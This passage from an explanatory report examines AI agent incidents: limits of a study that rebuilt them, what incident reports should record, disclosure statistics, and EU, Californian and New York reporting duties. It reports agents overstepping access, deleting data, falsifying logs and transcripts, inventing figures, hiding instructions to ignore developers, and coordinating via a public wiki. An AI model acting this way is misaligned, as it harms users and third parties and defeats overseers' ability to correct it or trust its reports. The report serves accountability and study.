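Public reports rarely include the standing instructions or the conversation that came before the damage. Wang and colleagues fill these gaps with neutral defaults, but these are invented and could change what an agent does. In 12 of the rebuilds, including versions of the Kiro outage and the DataTalks.Club deletion, no model reproduced the incident. The reports on those two describe the harmful command but little of the session that led to it, so the failure to reproduce the Kiro outage does not support Amazon's side in its dispute with the Financial Times' sources.

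The sessions are also short, with a median of 3 to 12 turns depending on the model. Jason Lemkin had been working with Replit's agent for more than a week when it deleted his database, and Anthropic reports that the runs in its four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. An agent that has spent hours on a failing approach may behave differently from one that has just started. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction because her inbox was so large. In 30 repeated sessions of the rebuild of her incident, GPT-5.6 Luna caused no harm.

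AI agents did most of the rebuilding, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 reconstructing the incidents and models from other companies reviewing the results. To check Sonnet's work, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, then ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33. But the findings on whether each incident recurred matched in only 6 of the 11 cases, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one incident, especially when that result depends on three sessions per model.

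In seven of the reproduced rebuilds, every control differed from the incident copy in more than the hazard, so those other differences may account for part of the measured effect.

Models might also have recognised a famous incident from their training data and acted accordingly. When the researchers showed three models the opening of each rebuild, the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108, and harm was about as common in those 12 as in the rest. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this doesn't show whether the models realised they were in a test.

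### A possible cause and the actual cause

The rebuilds provide evidence of sufficient causes, which are enough to produce a harm in a given setting, rather than of the actual cause, which produced it on a particular occasion. Even then, the causes are sufficient only in a loose sense, since the same hazard leads to harm in some sessions and not in others. Wang and colleagues call a report "correct" for a model if the hazard raises the model's harm rate. That word is too strong if readers take it to mean the experiment confirmed what happened in the original case.

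In their rebuild of the Medicare breach, the five models entered a restricted part of a simulated statistics portal in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 controls, which is one of the clearest results in the study. This is good evidence that current agents will use access that their task does not call for. However, the agents in the rebuild got in with a sign-in saved in the browser, whereas OpenAI told Services Australia that its agent had used a flaw in the real portal.

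The Replit rebuild has a similar gap. Amjad Masad's account of the deletion is consistent with a shared database, but it does not establish that the agent wiped the records by running tests, as the agents in the rebuild did. Another command run on that database could have caused the same loss. The experiment therefore supports Replit's decision to separate the databases more strongly than it supports any particular account of the agent's last steps.

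Only evidence from the incident itself can show what actually caused it. Anthropic's replays came closer to providing such evidence than ROGUE-AI could, because they used the original models and started from the original transcripts. A university team working from news reports and postmortems cannot run that kind of test.

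## What incident reports must contain and what they leave out

Most of the evidence from inside an incident belongs to the company that ran the agent or made its model, and that company usually decides what to publish. Manifold Security has tried to measure how much companies leave out. It sells software for detecting and responding to AI threats, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026), so it benefits if customers think companies disclose too little about incidents.

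### Manifold's count of 59 disclosures

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold's ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents on 30 October 2026. In each, an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. The events date from July 2025 to September 2026 and range from sandbox escapes to supply-chain compromises. Manifold found that:

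- the median time from the first action in an incident to the company's disclosure was 70 days;
- companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents, or about 14;
- they gave the exact model and version in 12%, or about 7;
- they did not fully reveal 92% of the "core details" of the agents' set-up, such as the model version, standing instructions and reasoning settings.

The 70-day median includes both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it takes to tell anyone. Anthropic found its January incident in August and published it in September, so most of the delay came before the company noticed. The Medicare breach took 96 days to become public, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 42 of them. The median also excludes undisclosed incidents, so the typical delay may be longer.

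The root-cause figure depends on Manifold's judgment, since a company that names only a faulty permission may believe it has fully disclosed the cause. IT Brew's article does not explain how Manifold chose the incidents or decided that a cause was "fully" disclosed.

The figure for models involves less judgment, because a disclosure either names the version or does not. Leaving out the version matters because Claude models differed widely in Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, so readers told only that "Claude" did something can tell little about which products might do it again.

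### What 23 experts would record

Pustozerova and colleagues' paper, the work of 23 experts, includes a preliminary list of what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Much of that information would also help explain accidents.

| What to record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Run-time trace: all messages and reasoning text | What the agent had read and written before the harmful step |
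| Memory and outside data: every read and write, with sources and versions | Whether somebody planted an instruction earlier |
| Tools: those available, those used, the exact inputs and responses, and any effect on the operating system | Whether the agent chose the wrong tool, misused the right one or received a faulty result |
| Identity, permissions and trust boundaries | Whether the agent acted with its user's access or its own |
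| Autonomy: what the design allowed and what the agent exercised | Which steps a person approved |
| Delegation: the full chain from the person or agent that started the task | Where the harmful request came from |
| Other agents: the planned and actual arrangement, and all messages between them | Whether the harm arose from the way agents interacted |

Several entries should record both what was planned and what happened, because the two can differ widely. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents' tools with the permissions of Android apps, which often request more access than they use.

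The list has no separate entry for the model and its version, perhaps because older schemes for reporting AI incidents already cover the model. It also does not specify which items should be required. A report meant to let others reproduce an incident needs different details from one meant for a court.

Much of this information disappears unless somebody saves it as the agent works. The text a model receives may exist only during the run, and an agent can alter its own logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. The experts therefore want tamper-resistant storage. The EU's AI Act requires operators to keep logs for at least six months but does not specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually.

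### The missing record of Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue's screenshots do not show the text that the surrounding program passed to the model before each command, so neither they nor an accurate count of the deleted emails can show whether the model received her orders to stop. If it did, the developer needs to change how the model behaves, but if it did not, even a perfectly obedient model would have carried on.

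Anthropic had the equivalent record for its January incident, in which a software fault kept the model from abandoning its task. Without the record of the model's attempts to quit, an investigator would probably have concluded that the model had refused to give up. The transcript is unpublished, so outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's reading of it.

### Legal duties in late 2026

European and American laws require some developers to report incidents, but mostly to officials.

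| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, in which one of the harms listed in the Act has occurred | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
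| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
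| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Largely modelled on California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must then investigate, and warn the authorities before doing anything to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article does not require anyone to publish the report.

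The duty probably has little practical effect yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so until it applies it is hard to say who has to report. Even after it applies, an ordinary coding agent may not count as high-risk.

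Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 and covers the companies whose models power most of the agents in the known cases. The details are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what signatories must report: the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also watch the news and incident databases, and give users and third parties a way to report incidents.

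If signatories comply, the AI Office should therefore receive the kind of root cause analyses that Manifold seldom found in public. But the public will not automatically see them, because *Article 55* makes information that authorities obtain under it confidential, including trade secrets.

**SB 53** applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

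- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

Almost none of the known agent incidents come close to the first three. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

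### Incidents during testing and training

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in July and August all occurred in tests. Rules that applied only to products that customers already use would therefore not cover these incidents.

The AI Act's position is unclear. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows this exclusion for models that a company uses internally. A model can count as on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

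The Hugging Face breach involved both an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI could argue that testing the research model did not put it into service. That argument is harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI might still argue that the Act does not cover an incident that happened during testing. In AISI's case, any duty would fall on the models' providers, even though AISI ran the test.

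SB 53 also covers models that are not on sale. Its clause on deception excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI would have to report this only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and whether it did is open to dispute.

The agents' use of a German wiki as a message board shows another gap in the reporting requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that thousands of unwanted posts on a dormant site fit neither the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches nor its category for serious harm. The posts may have been an early sign of the behaviour that later led to the Hugging Face breach, but regulators won't receive such signs if reporting is required only after harm occurs.

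### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI said after the wiki's discovery that it was "past time" to define standards for such cases. On 16 September 2026 it published the framework it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case for the company's safety and alignment teams to review. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three disclosure tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those that affect third parties, take longer, and they have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company may issue an early notice, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations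 can delay the details. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if their request to disclose a case is rejected.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The fixed deadlines therefore apply mainly to cases where outsiders have the least at stake. A victim may need the extra time to repair a flaw, but without a final deadline OpenAI can decide how long to wait before reporting.

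The six reports disclose behaviour that no law would clearly have required OpenAI to reveal. In one case, an unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries it used to continue its work, including directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for exposed credentials and invented earnings figures when it could not obtain the real ones. A group of agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services despite being told to use only local files.

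OpenAI described these as behaviours it had observed in the past six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, about 11 months before publication. Both could be right if OpenAI noticed that incident months later. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that each disclosure will cover what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour, which is far less than the experts' list. OpenAI also warns that the individual cases do not show how often its models misbehave.

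### The argument over fuller disclosure

The best argument for fuller disclosure is that companies have withheld information others could have used. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software registry RubyGems, only after third parties made them public. OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki activity because it did not consider it a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour. If it had published the case in June, other developers could have checked whether their own agents were leaving each other messages.

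The risk that a detailed report could help attackers justifies delaying its publication, but not withholding it permanently. The report may describe a flaw that other organisations have not repaired. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that companies may need to warn a product's users before the public, and he suggested the CVE system for software flaws as a model.

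Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows what incident reports record could design an attack that those reports would not capture. They add that someone could attack a company that has a duty to report purely to make it disclose its secrets. Publishing only totals would not fully protect those secrets, because a competitor could file carefully chosen reports and work out from the new totals what another company had reported.

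Privacy is the strongest objection to publishing complete transcripts. A full record of Yue's case would include her own emails and the messages other people had sent her. European data protection law also requires companies to limit the personal data they keep, which conflicts with the experts' wish to save everything an agent reads.

Companies may also want to protect trade secrets, such as an agent's standing instructions or the way several agents work together. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing such information can lead to under-reporting, and they cite the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

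The fourth concern is **legal exposure**. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. Companies have some reason to share that doubt, since California's lawsuit relies partly on a number that OpenAI itself allegedly gave the state.

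None of these objections explains well why only 12% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with an exact model and version. A company may want to hide the name of an unreleased model, and an agent's owner may not know which version a supplier was running. But for a product already on sale, the version reveals no personal data and gives an attacker little help. The same is true of the date the company discovered the incident and whether a person approved the harmful step.

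For more sensitive material, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who want to reproduce an incident and for courts. Public reports would use broad categories instead of a narrative, so that nobody could identify a victim from a rare combination of facts, but some useful lessons would be lost. An entry that classified the PocketOS case as "data deleted by a coding agent" would protect the company's customers, but others would not learn from it that a host might store backups in the same volume as the original data.

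Aviation rules partly address the fear of punishment. EU rules require people in the industry to report certain events. They also require that identifying details be removed, and they protect people from being penalised for reporting. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, whose members would agree to report AI incidents. The draft would let government agencies take part only as "non-controlling observers".
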